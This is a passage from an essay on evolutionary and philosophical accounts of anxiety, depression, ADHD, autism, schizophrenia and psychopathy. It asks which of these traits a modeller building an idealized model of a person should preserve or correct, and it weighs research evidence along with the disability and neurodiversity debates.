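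The principle only indirectly supports Ruth's refusal of an even chance of £10. Nesse suggests that it may help explain why people and other animals avoid risk and loss more than theories of rational choice recommend. But Ruth would risk only the £4 she gives up by gambling. The tendency that protects her from dogs might carry over to small bets, even though she has little to lose in them.

### Low mood and unreachable goals

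Low mood can be useful when effort is likely to fail. In Nesse's account, it makes people stop, wait and consider other plans. Suppose a woman is trying to open a restaurant. Each year of trying takes 10 units of effort and money, and success would be worth 100, so another year is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. If every bank has refused her a loan and the chance has fallen to 3%, discouragement saves her from wasting the year. But if she becomes discouraged after a single refusal, she may give up on a restaurant she could have opened.

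Nesse cites evidence that mood depends more on how fast people progress towards a goal than on whether they succeed or fail. When someone can neither reach a major goal nor give it up, ordinary low mood may deepen into clinical depression, which makes the goal even harder to reach. Studies have found that depression often fades once the person truly gives up the goal.

Researchers can mistake this kind of giving up for a defect. To screen possible antidepressants, they put rats in a beaker of water and favour drugs that make the rats swim for longer. But, as Nesse points out, rats that stop swimming float with their noses above the water. In the wild, floating would often be safer than swimming to exhaustion.

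Low mood can also reveal what a person values. One of Nesse's patients insisted she had no reason to be depressed, since she had just joined a brokerage firm at three times her old salary. She was reluctant to discuss having given up her career as a struggling artist. A modeller who removed her depression might conclude she wanted the brokerage job. But the modeller can't assume that every depression points to a lost goal. In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis found that about a third of his patients were responding to their situation, a third were responding excessively or in a distorted way, and a third had depressions unrelated to their current situation. Nesse's clinical experience is similar, though he would like to see controlled studies.

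### Does depression help people solve problems?

Andrews and Thomson (2009), in *The bright side of being blue*, argue that depression evolved as a response to hard problems, especially social dilemmas in which a person's goals conflict. In their view, depression makes people ruminate, or go over the problem repeatedly, which helps them break it into parts and work through each one. Losing interest in food, sex and company reduces distractions. They apply this analytical rumination hypothesis to much of what psychiatrists diagnose as major depression, as well as to passing sadness.

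Depressed people have trouble concentrating, which seems to count against the hypothesis. Andrews and Thomson reply that attention is limited, so someone absorbed in a failing marriage will do badly on a memory test. They compare depression to fever, which also disrupts work and sex but helps the body fight infection. They add that no study had shown depressed people to be worse at solving the problems that made them depressed. This was a fair criticism of the laboratory evidence, but it doesn't show that depression helps. *In the here and now*, a study of how depressed people think about the future, cites research in which they were less skilful at solving interpersonal problems and found decisions about them harder. Such problems are much closer than memory tests to the dilemmas the hypothesis is about.

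In *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis*, Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues (2020) followed 85 hospital patients with depression and 49 healthy people for about four months. The patients rated their problems as more complex than the healthy group did and spent more time thinking about the causes, but not about solutions. Patients who thought more about solutions in the first week had fewer symptoms in the fifth, but they were no more likely to recover fully and did not come to see their problems as simpler. The link with symptoms lost statistical significance when the researchers included outliers. All the patients were taking medication, so the study can't show the effect of rumination on its own.

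Most depressions end without treatment. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective* contrasts this with a fear of heights, which usually lasts for life unless the person does something about it. People who see depression as a useful defence can point to this recovery, but a broken rib also heals on its own without being useful. Depression often returns, and each episode makes another more likely. Nesse thinks this could be a defect, a by-product or an adjustment to bad surroundings.

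Suicide is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A defence can be useful on average even if it occasionally kills, as fever can, but suicide ends any chance of acting on a solution. Nesse lists brooding about death or suicide among the features of depression that are worse than useless. Another difficulty is that other mammals don't seem to ruminate over complex problems, as Yarkoni notes in *what's adaptive about depression?* He finds it more plausible, though not compelling, that low mood evolved for simpler purposes such as signalling defeat.

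### Are depressed people more realistic?

Andrews and Thomson also cite evidence that sad people judge some things more accurately. The best-known example is a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, described in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*. Students chose whether to press a button, then saw whether a light came on. The button had no effect on it. Students who weren't depressed overestimated their control, while mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had none. Psychologists called this depressive realism.

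If depressive realism were general, a modeller who made Ruth healthier might also make her less accurate. But *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* reports that Msetfi and colleagues found the effect only when the light came on often and there were long pauses between trials. Suppose a student presses in 20 trials and not in another 20, and the light comes on in 15 of each, so pressing makes no difference. If she also counts 40 pauses, when she can't press and the light never comes on, then the light came on 75% of the times she pressed and 25% of the times she didn't. By that count, she is right to connect the button with the light, and the depressed students may just have ignored the pauses.

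The finding also failed to replicate. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) found no link between depressive symptoms and lower overconfidence or a weaker illusion of control. According to Disabled World's *depressive realism*, the online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, possibly because of anxiety. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, reports a study in which people with many depressive symptoms underestimated how often good things happened to them. A modeller who wants an accurate view of the world therefore has little reason to prefer a depressed person's view.

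However, the philosophical paper *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* argues that some irrational beliefs help people act and cope, so accuracy may not be all that matters. A modeller who corrected every flattering belief might leave someone with the same goals but less energy to pursue them.

### How useful defences go wrong

A defence can be too weak as well as too strong. Nesse calls a dangerous lack of anxiety "hypophobia". People with hypophobia don't ask for treatment, but they turn up in accident wards, unemployment lines and courts. A modeller who learns about disorders from people who seek help will miss them, so the modeller's corrections for anxiety will make the modelled people bolder on average.

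In panic disorder, a normally sensible rule can keep lowering the threshold for panic. Someone who has narrowly escaped two lions should flee sooner the next time. But people who have a panic attack in a supermarket react as if they had escaped a real danger, so their threshold falls and another attack becomes more likely. Some stop leaving the house, which modern life makes possible. The threshold can change a great deal without changing how bad the person thinks an injury would be, so a modeller who treated the lower threshold as a new value would misinterpret the disorder. Nesse suggests that several months of medication can reset the system.

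In generalized anxiety disorder, the one fear in 100 that proves justified can seem to justify the next 99. This resembles the smoke-detector rule, but that rule applies only when the response can prevent harm. If Ruth's partner is late, imagining a car crash doesn't make the drive safer. Worry like this does harm without protecting anyone, so it wouldn't be worthwhile however likely a crash was.

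Nesse considers it a pervasive mistake to treat every bad feeling as a disease, and an equally serious one to treat panic disorder or severe depression as an adaptation. *Why Do Mental Disorders Persist?* (2022) examines why natural selection left everyone with traits that can fail in these ways. It likewise rejects the question of how a disorder increases reproductive success.

### Keeping the defence without every false alarm

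An idealized human model should keep the capacity for anxiety and low mood. According to Nesse, people born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood, and a person who could not feel fear or discouragement would also lack protection most people rely on. A modeller who removed these feelings would have to supply another way to notice danger and abandon hopeless plans.

The capacity for anxiety is useful, but that doesn't show that Ruth's level of anxiety is. Nesse thinks that most gene variants behind differences in mood have effects too small to have mattered much for reproduction. He allows that socially anxious people may attract fewer attacks, but expects that people near the average do best on most traits. This gives a modeller no evolutionary reason to protect Ruth's level of anxiety, and no good reason to call it damage. The modeller should correct her mistaken beliefs about danger,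 see how cautious she still is, and ask whether she endorses that caution.

Clinical extremes need a different approach, because a panic attack in a supermarket or a depression that has outlasted its cause is poor evidence of what a person values. A modeller can reasonably ask what the person would choose without the panic or depression, but should first find out what the distress is about. Treating the depression of Nesse's patient, for example, would not settle whether she wanted to be a broker or an artist.

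## Are ADHD, autism, psychosis and psychopathy specializations or damage?

Everyone feels anxious or low at times, so a modeller can ask how much of either feeling is useful. That approach works less well for conditions that most people never have. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes people distractible, restless and impulsive. Autistic people communicate and socialize differently and often have intense interests. People with psychosis, of which schizophrenia is the best-known form, lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations. Psychopathy combines callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse.

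Leaving these conditions out of a model of a person may remove little except harm if they are damage. But if they are extreme forms of useful specializations, leaving them out could also remove abilities that the person, or the people around them, depend on.

### The specialised minds hypothesis

In 2022, Adam Hunt and his doctoral supervisor at the University of Zurich, Adrian Jaeggi, argued that human evolution produced specialists. Hunt's summary, *The Evolution of Specialised Minds* (Cambridge University Press), contrasts this with the view that personality differences are noise around a single best type. Hunter-gatherers notice who is good at what, and they give status to people who help the group. Some roles are explicit, such as healer, and others just suit a certain personality.

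Each person gains more from a role when fewer people fill it, so frequency-dependent selection could preserve several kinds of mind at once. Genes need not determine a person's role. A child with a slight inherited inclination to work with tools might take up toolmaking, practise for years and come to think like a toolmaker. Biologists call this capacity to develop differently in different circumstances "developmental plasticity".

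Demand for a specialist can run out quickly. Singh and Henrich (2020) counted the ceremonies that shamans performed in two villages. The busiest shaman performed 32% of them and the second busiest 14%. The other 37 averaged less than 1.5% each, so a fortieth shaman could expect very little work.

Hunt and Jaeggi propose that the milder forms of a trait are useful specializations and that disorders appear at the extremes. For example, two systematic, detail-loving parents might have a child who inherits more of the tendency than is useful. Hunt and Jaeggi also accept that some cases, probably including the most disabling, have no function and are caused by brain injuries and new mutations.

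Much of their evidence is indirect. The traits appear early in life, are partly heritable, usually have no obvious pathological cause and affect how many children people have. We would expect this from an adaptation, but also most of it from a slight inherited fault in brain development.

### How rare can a specialization be?

Hunt and Jaeggi use the size of ancestral groups to estimate how rare a specialization can be. If a lone specialist has more children than other members of the group, but a second specialist would compete with the first, the type should spread until there is about one in every group. If most groups have none, a lone specialist probably had no such advantage. The lowest plausible prevalence is therefore 1/G, where G is the group size.

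Hunter-gatherers typically live in bands of about 28, but bands also meet to trade and find marriage partners, in gatherings that average about 165 people. Hunt and Jaeggi use the larger number because specialists from neighbouring bands can compete with each other. This gives a minimum of one specialist per 165 people, or 0.6%.

G should include only people who could compete for the role. If half of the 165 are children, a specialization that appears in adulthood must occur in at least 1 in 82 adults, or 1.2%. Schizophrenia affects about 0.7% of people at some point in their lives and usually begins in late adolescence or later. It fails the test because there would have been only about one case for every two gatherings. ADHD and mild autistic traits, at about 7% each, pass easily, since nearly every band would have included someone with them.

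Full psychopathy is too rare to be a specialization of adult men. Between 1% and 2% of men have it, so a gathering with 41 adult men would include fewer than one of them on average. But 10–12% of people have a broader psychopathic personality, which is common enough to be a specialization.

A specialization can be rarer than the formula's minimum. Suppose a specialist gains one unit of reproductive success when they are the only one in a gathering, but loses three when there are others. If specialists are spread randomly across gatherings, they break even when three-quarters of them are the only one in theirs. This happens at a prevalence of just under 0.2%, a third of the minimum. Hunt and Jaeggi offer the formula as a prompt for research and note other exceptions, such as a type that develops only after a harsh childhood.

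The result also depends on how doctors diagnose autism. Hunt and Jaeggi use an estimate that 0.97% of people are autistic, about 40% of whom have an intellectual disability. They conclude that autism with intellectual disability, at 0.39%, is too rare to be a specialization. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported autism in 3.2% of eight-year-olds in the areas it monitors, again about 40% of them with an intellectual disability. That would put autism with intellectual disability at 1.3%, which is common enough to pass, even though the change between the two estimates was in diagnosis and not in ancestral groups.

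A common trait may still have no function. Short-sightedness is far more common than ADHD, autism, psychosis or psychopathy, but that doesn't make it a specialization.

### The case for many small mutations

Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, explain conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder by mutation–selection balance across the thousands of genes that affect behaviour. Rare mutations can add up to a common disorder. Suppose the average person carries 100 rare, slightly harmful mutations that affect the brain, and the number varies by chance. About 1% of people would carry 124 or more. If a disorder appears at that level, one person in 100 would have it, even though two patients might share none of these mutations.

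Keller and Miller consider two other explanations. The first is that the relevant gene variants did no harm among our ancestors, which they find implausible because patients today are so impaired and have so few children. The second is that the variants were sometimes useful. If so, selection should have made some of them common, and geneticists should already have found them. Alternatively, selection should have favoured people who could switch strategies as circumstances changed, but then the differences between people would not be heritable. Mutation also explains why older fathers, who pass on more new mutations, are more likely to have children with some of these disorders, and why inbreeding raises the risk.

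Geneticists have since found many common variants that each raise the risk of schizophrenia by a tiny amount. According to *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits*, a harmful variant can become common by chance if its effect is small enough, so the fact that these variants are common doesn't show that they were useful. According to *Genomic insights into schizophrenia*, selection has acted weakly against the common risk variants, and there is little evidence that it favoured them, though it may have preserved variety at some points in the genome.

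*High mental disorder rates are based on invalid measures* (2006), a reply to Keller and Miller, suggests a possibility between specialization and damage: some disorders may be unlucky combinations of normal variants. Someone might inherit a vivid imagination from one parent and a suspicious nature from the other, and become ill from the combination. A modeller would then have no fault to repair and would have to decide which normal trait to change.

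### Schizophrenia and the relatives of patients

A harmful condition could also persist because the genes that contribute to it help people who carry fewer of them. Klimkeit and Bradshaw (2006) objected that Keller and Miller had overlooked such benefits to patients' relatives.

*Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa, or Substance Abuse vs Their Unaffected Siblings* (Power et al., 2013) compared how many children patients and their siblings had, using Swedish registers covering about 2.3 million people born between 1950 and 1970. Men with schizophrenia had 23% as many children as men in the general population, and women with schizophrenia had 47% as many as other women. The patients' unaffected sisters had only 2–3% more children than average, and their unaffected brothers had slightly fewer. Even if each sister had 3% more, it would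 take about 18 sisters to make up for the shortfall of one woman with schizophrenia (0.53/0.03).

The study did not count benefits to cousins and more distant relatives. Medication, long hospital stays and contraception also make modern Sweden a poor guide to ancestral life. But if the genes gave siblings a large advantage, a study of so many people should show some sign of it. The method can detect such an advantage, since it found that the siblings of people with depression had enough extra children to make up for the patients' smaller families.

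Relatives might benefit in ways that do not affect how many children they have. *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (Power and colleagues, 2015) added up the common risk variants that each of about 86,000 Icelanders carried. Members of national societies for actors, dancers, musicians, visual artists and writers had higher average scores than other people.

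The scores accounted for only about a quarter of 1% of the difference between members and non-members. The geneticist David Cutler told the *Guardian* that if the gap between him and a real artist were a mile, the findings would explain 13 feet of it. Joining a society of artists is also a rough measure of creativity, since it depends partly on a willingness to live on an uncertain income.

Modelling what a patient would want without her delusions leaves her relatives unchanged. But given these results, simulating a whole population without any genetic risk of schizophrenia might produce very slightly fewer artists, because it also changes people who were never ill.

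### Is autism one condition?

The registers show a similar pattern for autism. Autistic men had 25% as many children as other men, autistic women had 48% as many as other women, and the brothers of autistic people also had slightly fewer than average. But when these people, born between 1950 and 1970, were growing up, doctors rarely diagnosed autism in anyone who spoke fluently and did well at school. The figures therefore mostly cover people with severe difficulties, and we can infer little from them about the milder traits that are supposed to be useful.

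The main evolutionary accounts of autism start from the same strengths, including attention to detail, pattern recognition and spatial reasoning. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen thinks these strengths suited autistic people to be toolmakers and inventors. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice thinks people with autistic traits had children later, after years of learning a skill, and then provided for them well. The biologist Bernard Crespi instead proposes that autism is a by-product of selection for intelligence. Intelligence has several components, and autism may result when some develop out of proportion to the rest. In that case, the strengths would be real, but selection would never have favoured autistic people as specialists.

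Genetic evidence fits Crespi's proposal at least as well as the other two. In *Identification of common genetic risk variants for autism spectrum disorder* (2019), Grove and colleagues found that common variants that make autism more likely also tend to go with slightly more education. The genetic correlation was about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same variants affect both in the same way. This could mean that autistic traits were useful in themselves, or only that some of the same genes also affect school success.

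Two studies from 2025 suggest that no single account covers everyone diagnosed with autism. *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs* (Litman et al.) sorted 5,392 autistic children and teenagers into four groups based on 239 traits. The largest group (37%) had social and behavioural difficulties, often with ADHD or anxiety, but had reached early milestones, such as walking, at the usual age. Another 34% had milder difficulties of the same kinds, 19% had developmental delays, and 10% had severe difficulties in all these areas.

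The groups also differed genetically. Children with severe difficulties of every kind had more damaging new mutations (ones neither parent carried) than the other groups. Children with developmental delays were more likely than the others to carry rare inherited variants. In the group with mainly social and behavioural difficulties, the mutations tended to affect genes that become active later in childhood.

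*Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis* (Zhang and colleagues) identifies two sets of common variants linked to autism that overlap only partly, with a genetic correlation of 0.38. One is associated with early diagnosis and with communication difficulties in early childhood. The other is associated with later diagnosis and with difficulties that grow in adolescence, and it overlaps more with the genetics of ADHD and depression. Common variants explained about 11% of the variation in age at diagnosis, so a person's age at diagnosis is a poor guide to which variants they carry.

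Neither study tested whether autism ever had a function, and different traits or statistical methods might produce a different number of groups. But selection cannot have favoured a mutation that first appeared in the child who has it, so specialization is a poor explanation for autism caused by such mutations. Specialization could still explain autism that comes mainly from common variants.

Removing autism from a model of a person could therefore mean very different things, depending on the person. If a new mutation disrupted a child's early development, a modeller can at least imagine the child without that mutation. But the autism of a woman diagnosed at 30 may have no separate cause, only thousands of common genetic variants that also influence how she thinks and what she is good at.

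### ADHD and when to leave a bush

*Beyond Comorbidity*, a 2026 paper on evolution and neurodivergence, sets out the case for ADHD as an adaptation. Everyone has to balance using what they know against exploring something new, and people with ADHD tend to explore more. This can be a disadvantage in an office, but it may have helped foragers.

Barack and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with an online game, which Hedrih (2024) describes in *Individuals with ADHD may be better at foraging*. In four two-minute rounds, 457 Americans picked virtual berries from bushes that yielded less the more they were picked. Players could move to a fresh bush at any time, but moving took one second in some rounds and five in others. Afterwards they answered questions about ADHD symptoms. Those who screened positive left bushes sooner and collected berries faster.

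An example with invented numbers shows why this could happen. Suppose each pick takes one second and successive picks from a bush yield 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 berries. If the next bush is one second away, it is best to leave after two picks, which gives 17 berries every three seconds, or 5.7 per second. Staying for four picks gives 5 per second. If the next bush is five seconds away, it is best to stay for four picks, which gives 2.8 per second, while leaving after two gives 2.4. A restless player who always leaves after two picks therefore does about 13% better than one who always stays for four when bushes are close together, and about 13% worse when they are far apart.

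Players in the experiment generally stayed too long, and people who screened positive did better because they made this mistake less. A modeller who treated the majority's behaviour as the standard and the rest as error would have corrected the better players towards the worse ones.

The game is weak evidence about diagnosed ADHD, though. According to Newshub's *ADHD could have been evolutionary advantage for early humans* (2024), 206 of the 457 players screened positive, and the researchers stressed that this was not a diagnosis. At the usual adult rate of about 4%, only about 18 of the players would have ADHD, so most of the 206 were probably just somewhat distractible. In Smithsonian magazine's *ADHD Traits Might Have Helped Hunter-Gatherers Collect More Food While Foraging*, the psychiatrist Annie Swanepoel objects that the game had plenty of berries, while many early hunter-gatherers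 faced scarcity.

*Hyperdopaminergic States Bias Explorations–Exploitation Trade‐Off in Foraging and Impair Survival* (Chi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied fruit flies with a mutation that increases signalling by dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. When food was everywhere, these flies ate as much as ordinary flies and survived as well. When food was scarce, available only in one narrow tube, they explored more, ate less often and mostly died by the fifth day, while ordinary flies survived.

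Chi and colleagues also gave ordinary flies amphetamine, which raises dopamine. It did no harm when given during the three days the flies were learning where the food was, but it shortened their lives when given afterwards. Exploring seems to have harmed them most once they had nothing left to find. The mutant flies also burn energy faster than ordinary ones, and a mutant fly is only a rough model of a person with ADHD, but the result supports Swanepoel's doubt about a game with unlimited bushes.

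People with ADHD do not always gain from exploring. *Exploring the steps of learning* describes an experiment by Addicott and colleagues in which adults chose repeatedly among six options with different chances of a reward. Those with ADHD explored more and earned fewer points than the comparison group on all three days of testing.

Their exploration may also be less deliberate than the word suggests. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, a preregistered study of 580 people, found a correlation of 0.157 between ADHD symptoms and a tendency to choose at random, regardless of the options' value. This explains only about 2.5% of the differences between people. Still, it suggests that some of what looks like a taste for novelty is error in choosing, and that it would be wrong to model all of it as a preference.

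Older evidence for ADHD as an adaptation came from a single gene. One version of DRD4, a dopamine receptor gene, is more common in nomadic populations, and early studies linked it to ADHD. *Dopamine receptor genetic polymorphisms and body composition in undernourished pastoralists* (Eisenberg, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) compared 65 nomadic and 87 recently settled men among the Ariaal, herders in northern Kenya who are chronically short of food. Men who carried this version were better nourished than non-carriers among the nomads but worse nourished than non-carriers among the settled men.

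We would expect this if the version suits a nomadic life, but few of the men carried it. The version made up 19.4% of the copies of the gene, so only about 23 of the nomads and 30 of the settled men would have carried it. Eisenberg and colleagues measured body size, not attention or number of children, and one gene explains very little of the difference between people with and without ADHD.

Studies of many genes suggest the opposite. *Genomic analysis of the natural history of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* compared modern and ancient DNA and concluded that selection has long acted against the variants that now raise the risk of ADHD. These variants have become less common since the Palaeolithic, long before farming. This timing does not fit well with the popular idea that ADHD helped hunters until farming replaced hunting, though ADHD could still have suited some earlier way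 of life. The variants explain only a modest share of ADHD, and most probably do not affect it themselves but lie near variants that do.

### Psychopathy as a strategy for cheating

The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995) that some people are adapted to exploit others. Like hawks in the hawk–dove game, cheats do best when they are rare, because most people are still trusting. Cheats therefore remain a minority. Mealey thought that some people inherit this strategy and others develop it in response to bad circumstances.

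If psychopathy is an adaptation, psychopaths' brains should have developed normally. Pullman and colleagues tested this in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (2021) by looking at handedness. About one person in ten is not right-handed, and the proportion is higher among people whose early brain development went wrong. If psychopathy results from such a problem, psychopaths should be less likely than other people to be right-handed. The paper combined 16 studies and found no such difference in the general public, among offenders or among psychiatric patients.

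The test could easily miss a modest effect. If, for example, 13% of psychopaths and 10% of other people are not right-handed, researchers would need about 1,770 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few studies of psychopathy are nearly that large. Even if psychopaths develop normally, that would not prove that psychopathy is an adaptation, since much ordinary variation in personality also involves no damage and may have no function.

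Among offenders, those who were more callous and manipulative tended to be right-handed more often, while those who were more impulsive and antisocial tended to be right-handed less often. Psychopathy, like autism, may therefore combine traits with different origins. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review that strongly favours evolutionary explanations, describes knowledge of how selection acts on personality as rudimentary.

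Even good evidence for Mealey's account would give other people no reason to want psychopathy preserved, because on that account psychopaths gain by cheating them. For the other three conditions, any benefit would go to different people. Researchers have not shown for any condition that a group did better because some members had it.

| Condition | Best evidence for a function | Best evidence against | Who might benefit |
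|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | People who screened positive did better in a foraging game | People with ADHD earned less in another task, and selection has acted against the risk variants | The person, where moving on costs little |
| Schizophrenia | Artists have slightly higher genetic risk | Patients have far fewer children, and siblings do not make up the difference | Relatives, very slightly |
| Autism | Strengths in detail, patterns and spatial reasoning | Damaging new mutations in some groups, and few children among people with a diagnosis | The person, mainly with milder traits, and perhaps the group |
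| Psychopathy | No sign of disturbed brain development in studies of handedness | Impulsive, antisocial offenders are less often right-handed, and the test could miss modest effects | The person, at the expense of others |

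## Who decides that a trait is a disorder, and what do people who have it want?

Doctors diagnose ADHD and autism without knowing whether natural selection ever favoured them. A modeller who plans to remove only disorders is therefore relying on the committees of psychiatrists who write the diagnostic manuals, and these committees change their minds. The American manual listed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. A modeller who followed it in 1970 would have treated gay people's desires as errors and replaced them with heterosexual ones. Philosophers have tried to find a better test for disorder than the current manual.

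### Harmful dysfunction

By Jerome Wakefield's test, a person has a disorder if some mechanism in them fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and if this failure harms them. The argument that severe autism is a disorder therefore rests on two premises: that evolution gave people mechanisms for communicating with one another which fail in severely autistic people, and that the failure makes their lives worse.

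Under this definition, a disorder requires both harm and a faulty mechanism. Ruth's fear may make her miserable, but she has no disorder if her fear mechanism is working as natural selection shaped it to work. Someone whose brain cannot learn to read may have a faulty mechanism, but it is not a disorder in a society without writing, because it does no harm there.

The first part of Wakefield's definition requires facts about natural selection that researchers mostly lack. Critics suspect that people fill the gap by assuming that whatever is usual today is what evolution selected for. They also point out that selection may have favoured a mechanism for one effect 100,000 years ago and for another more recently, and that no biological fact determines which period counts.

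The second part raises the question of who decides what is harmful. Fagerberg (2023), reviewing a collection of essays on Wakefield's work, reports that the philosopher Rachel Cooper objects to Wakefield's idea of harm as whatever society disvalues. If Ruth had a faulty fear mechanism and lived among people who admired caution, she would be healthy by this standard. She would become disordered if they came to admire daring, even if she had not changed.

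Wakefield and two colleagues applied his test to autism in 2020. They rejected the general claim that autism is a natural human variation, but held that "high-functioning" autism is not usually a disorder. Bošnjak (2023), in *Is Autism a Mental Disorder According to the Harmful Dysfunction View?*, finds most of their argument plausible but thinks they have too little support for exempting the whole "high-functioning" group. He would decide case by case. A modeller who agreed would have to examine each person rather than work from a list of diagnoses.

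### Judging a trait by its surroundings

The philosopher Robert Chapman thinks Wakefield looks for dysfunction in the wrong place. In an ecological account published in 2021, Chapman assesses traits as ecologists assess species, by what they contribute to the system they are part of. A trait is functional if it tends to help a person or a group persist. It can help one while hindering the other, and it can help only in some surroundings. Chapman therefore sees dysfunction as a clash between a mind and other minds or its surroundings, and thinks it is a mistake to locate it inside the autistic person.

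For example, an autistic woman may miss her colleagues' hints that a subject is closed. As a result, she may miss out on a promotion, but she may also report a safety fault that everyone else has ignored out of tact. On Wakefield's account she may have a failed mechanism, while on Chapman's the same trait works badly for her but well for the company.

This account considers present and future effects, which researchers can study more easily than ancient selection. But whether a trait helps a group persist is a poor guide to its value, since ruthlessness in a soldier may help an army survive. It is also a poor guide to what Ruth wants. If her worrying protects her village from floods, the ecological account gives the village a reason to keep her anxious, whatever she thinks about it. Chapman insists that people have value and rights regardless of their usefulness, so a modeller cannot decide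 what to keep from function alone.

Chapman also makes an exception for anencephaly, in which babies are born without most of the brain, and regards it as inherently dysfunctional. If some conditions are dysfunctional in any surroundings, we need a way to recognize them, and Chapman does not claim to do this more easily than Wakefield does.

### Harder, but worse?

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes addresses harm more directly. Barnes (2009), in *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, examines a common argument about physical disability:

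1. A disability makes life harder.
2. It therefore lowers a person's quality of life.
3. It therefore makes the person worse off.

Barnes replies that the second step confuses local harm with overall harm. A disability may lower someone's quality of life in one respect, which Barnes calls a local harm, without lowering it overall. Suppose blindness lowers a woman's wellbeing by 5 units by making it harder to get around but raises it by 7 through other experiences. She is better off by 2, whereas a woman who loses 5 and gains 1 is worse off by 4. Barnes compares disability with being gay, which has made many people's lives harder without making them worse overall. One of her examples is Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind and who felt inclined to refuse a cure when one seemed possible.

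In later work Barnes calls this the "mere-difference" view. On this view, disability is bad for some people but does not by itself make people worse off. The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that this would make it hard to explain why causing a disability is wrong. Barnes answers in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016) that there need not be a single explanation. For example, blinding a stranger violates his consent, while a parent's decision about a child raises different questions.

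Barnes's main evidence is what disabled people say about their own lives. She accepts that they can be mistaken. But other people have often wrongly dismissed what minorities say about themselves, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, and have done great harm by it. Studies also find that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. This gives us reason to distrust a modeller's judgment when it rests on a horrified reaction to imagining Atkinson's blindness.

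This argument is harder to extend to the mind, and Barnes limits her account to physical disability. Going blind changed what Atkinson could see, but there is no reason to think it made her a worse judge of her own life. But depression can make a person's whole life look worthless, including the parts that have gone well, so a depressed person's testimony may partly be a symptom.

### The people the argument leaves out

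Pier Jaarsma and Stellan Welin argued in *Autism as a Natural Human Variation* (2012) that high-functioning autistic people mainly need society to accept and accommodate them, so it is wrong to treat their autism as a disorder. The claim does not cover autistic people with intellectual disabilities, because they have difficulties that acceptance would not remove.

Both sides have criticized this division. In *Accommodating Autistics and Treating Autism*, Lim argues that IQ is irrelevant to whether society should accommodate someone. In *Does the heterogeneity of autism undermine the neurodiversity paradigm?*, Hughes argues that some ways of being autistic cause harm that is not wholly due to discrimination or unjust social arrangements. He also doubts that advocates can avoid this problem by separating high-functioning from low-functioning autism, or by attributing the harm to co-occurring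 conditions.

Families have described that harm. VQR's *Profound Autism, Visible* (2026), with an essay by Amy Lutz, begins with a patient in an Illinois hospital who is black and blue from punching himself in the face. His hands are strapped to the bed rails so that he cannot attack the nurses or his mother, who is covered in bite marks. A more tolerant society seems unlikely to prevent such injuries.

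In 2021 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people like him. The term covers people aged eight or over who need an adult at hand at all times (Siegel, Lord and colleagues, *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism*, 2026). The commission expected most of them to have an IQ below 50 or speak few or no words. Using the IQ and language criteria, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention classified 26.7% of autistic eight-year-olds as profoundly autistic. The share fell when a later study also considered how well children managed everyday tasks, according to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026).

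Supporters of the term "profound autism" want researchers to stop neglecting the people it describes. *Autism Early Intervention* reports that treatment studies increasingly exclude children with severe intellectual disabilities and little speech. Some parents go further and deny that people who speak against a cure have the same condition as their children. *Defining Profound Autism* (Pitney, 2026) quotes one father who writes that a person capable of arguing against such studies "is not autistic on a scale that I care to recognize".

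Critics of the term "profound autism" worry that it encourages people to stop listening to those it describes. *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"* (Kapp, 2023) reviews evidence that autistic people who speak very little can communicate, especially with responsive partners, and can advocate for themselves. Tests that depend on speech can also hide their abilities. The Institute of Neurodiversity's *Neurotypicality* argues that it is odd to treat an autistic person's intellectual disability as a measure of their autism, since nobody would call a non-autistic person with an intellectual disability "profoundly neurotypical".

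Lutz (2025), in *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs*, warns of the opposite mistake of assuming an "intact mind", the belief that even profoundly autistic people have typical intelligence that their condition conceals. A modeller who asks what such a person would want if he could speak easily makes the same assumption, because the answer comes from an imagined man with a different mind. Facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand while they type, shows this danger. When researchers in the 1990s showed the two of them different pictures, the typed answers matched what the helper had seen.

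Accepting a condition doesn't rule out treating what harms the person who has it. In Psychiatric Times' *The Neurodiversity Paradigm in Psychiatry* (2021), Chapman supports people who find medication for ADHD or bipolar disorder helpful, and says that people with more complex disabilities should get more support. Doctors can treat an autistic boy's epilepsy and try to stop him hitting himself without trying to make him less autistic. A modeller could likewise remove the self-injury from an idealized model of the boy and keep his love of spinning wheels.

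This is a good rule when the harm can be separated from the rest of the person, but it helps less when it can't. If a new mutation disrupted the boy's whole development, as happens in some genetic subgroups of autism, then his lack of language is part of a mind that developed differently throughout. The people who care for him can still learn a good deal about what he wants from what he seeks out and avoids, but they can't learn what he would think of having a different mind.

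### Is autistic people's social difficulty a mismatch?

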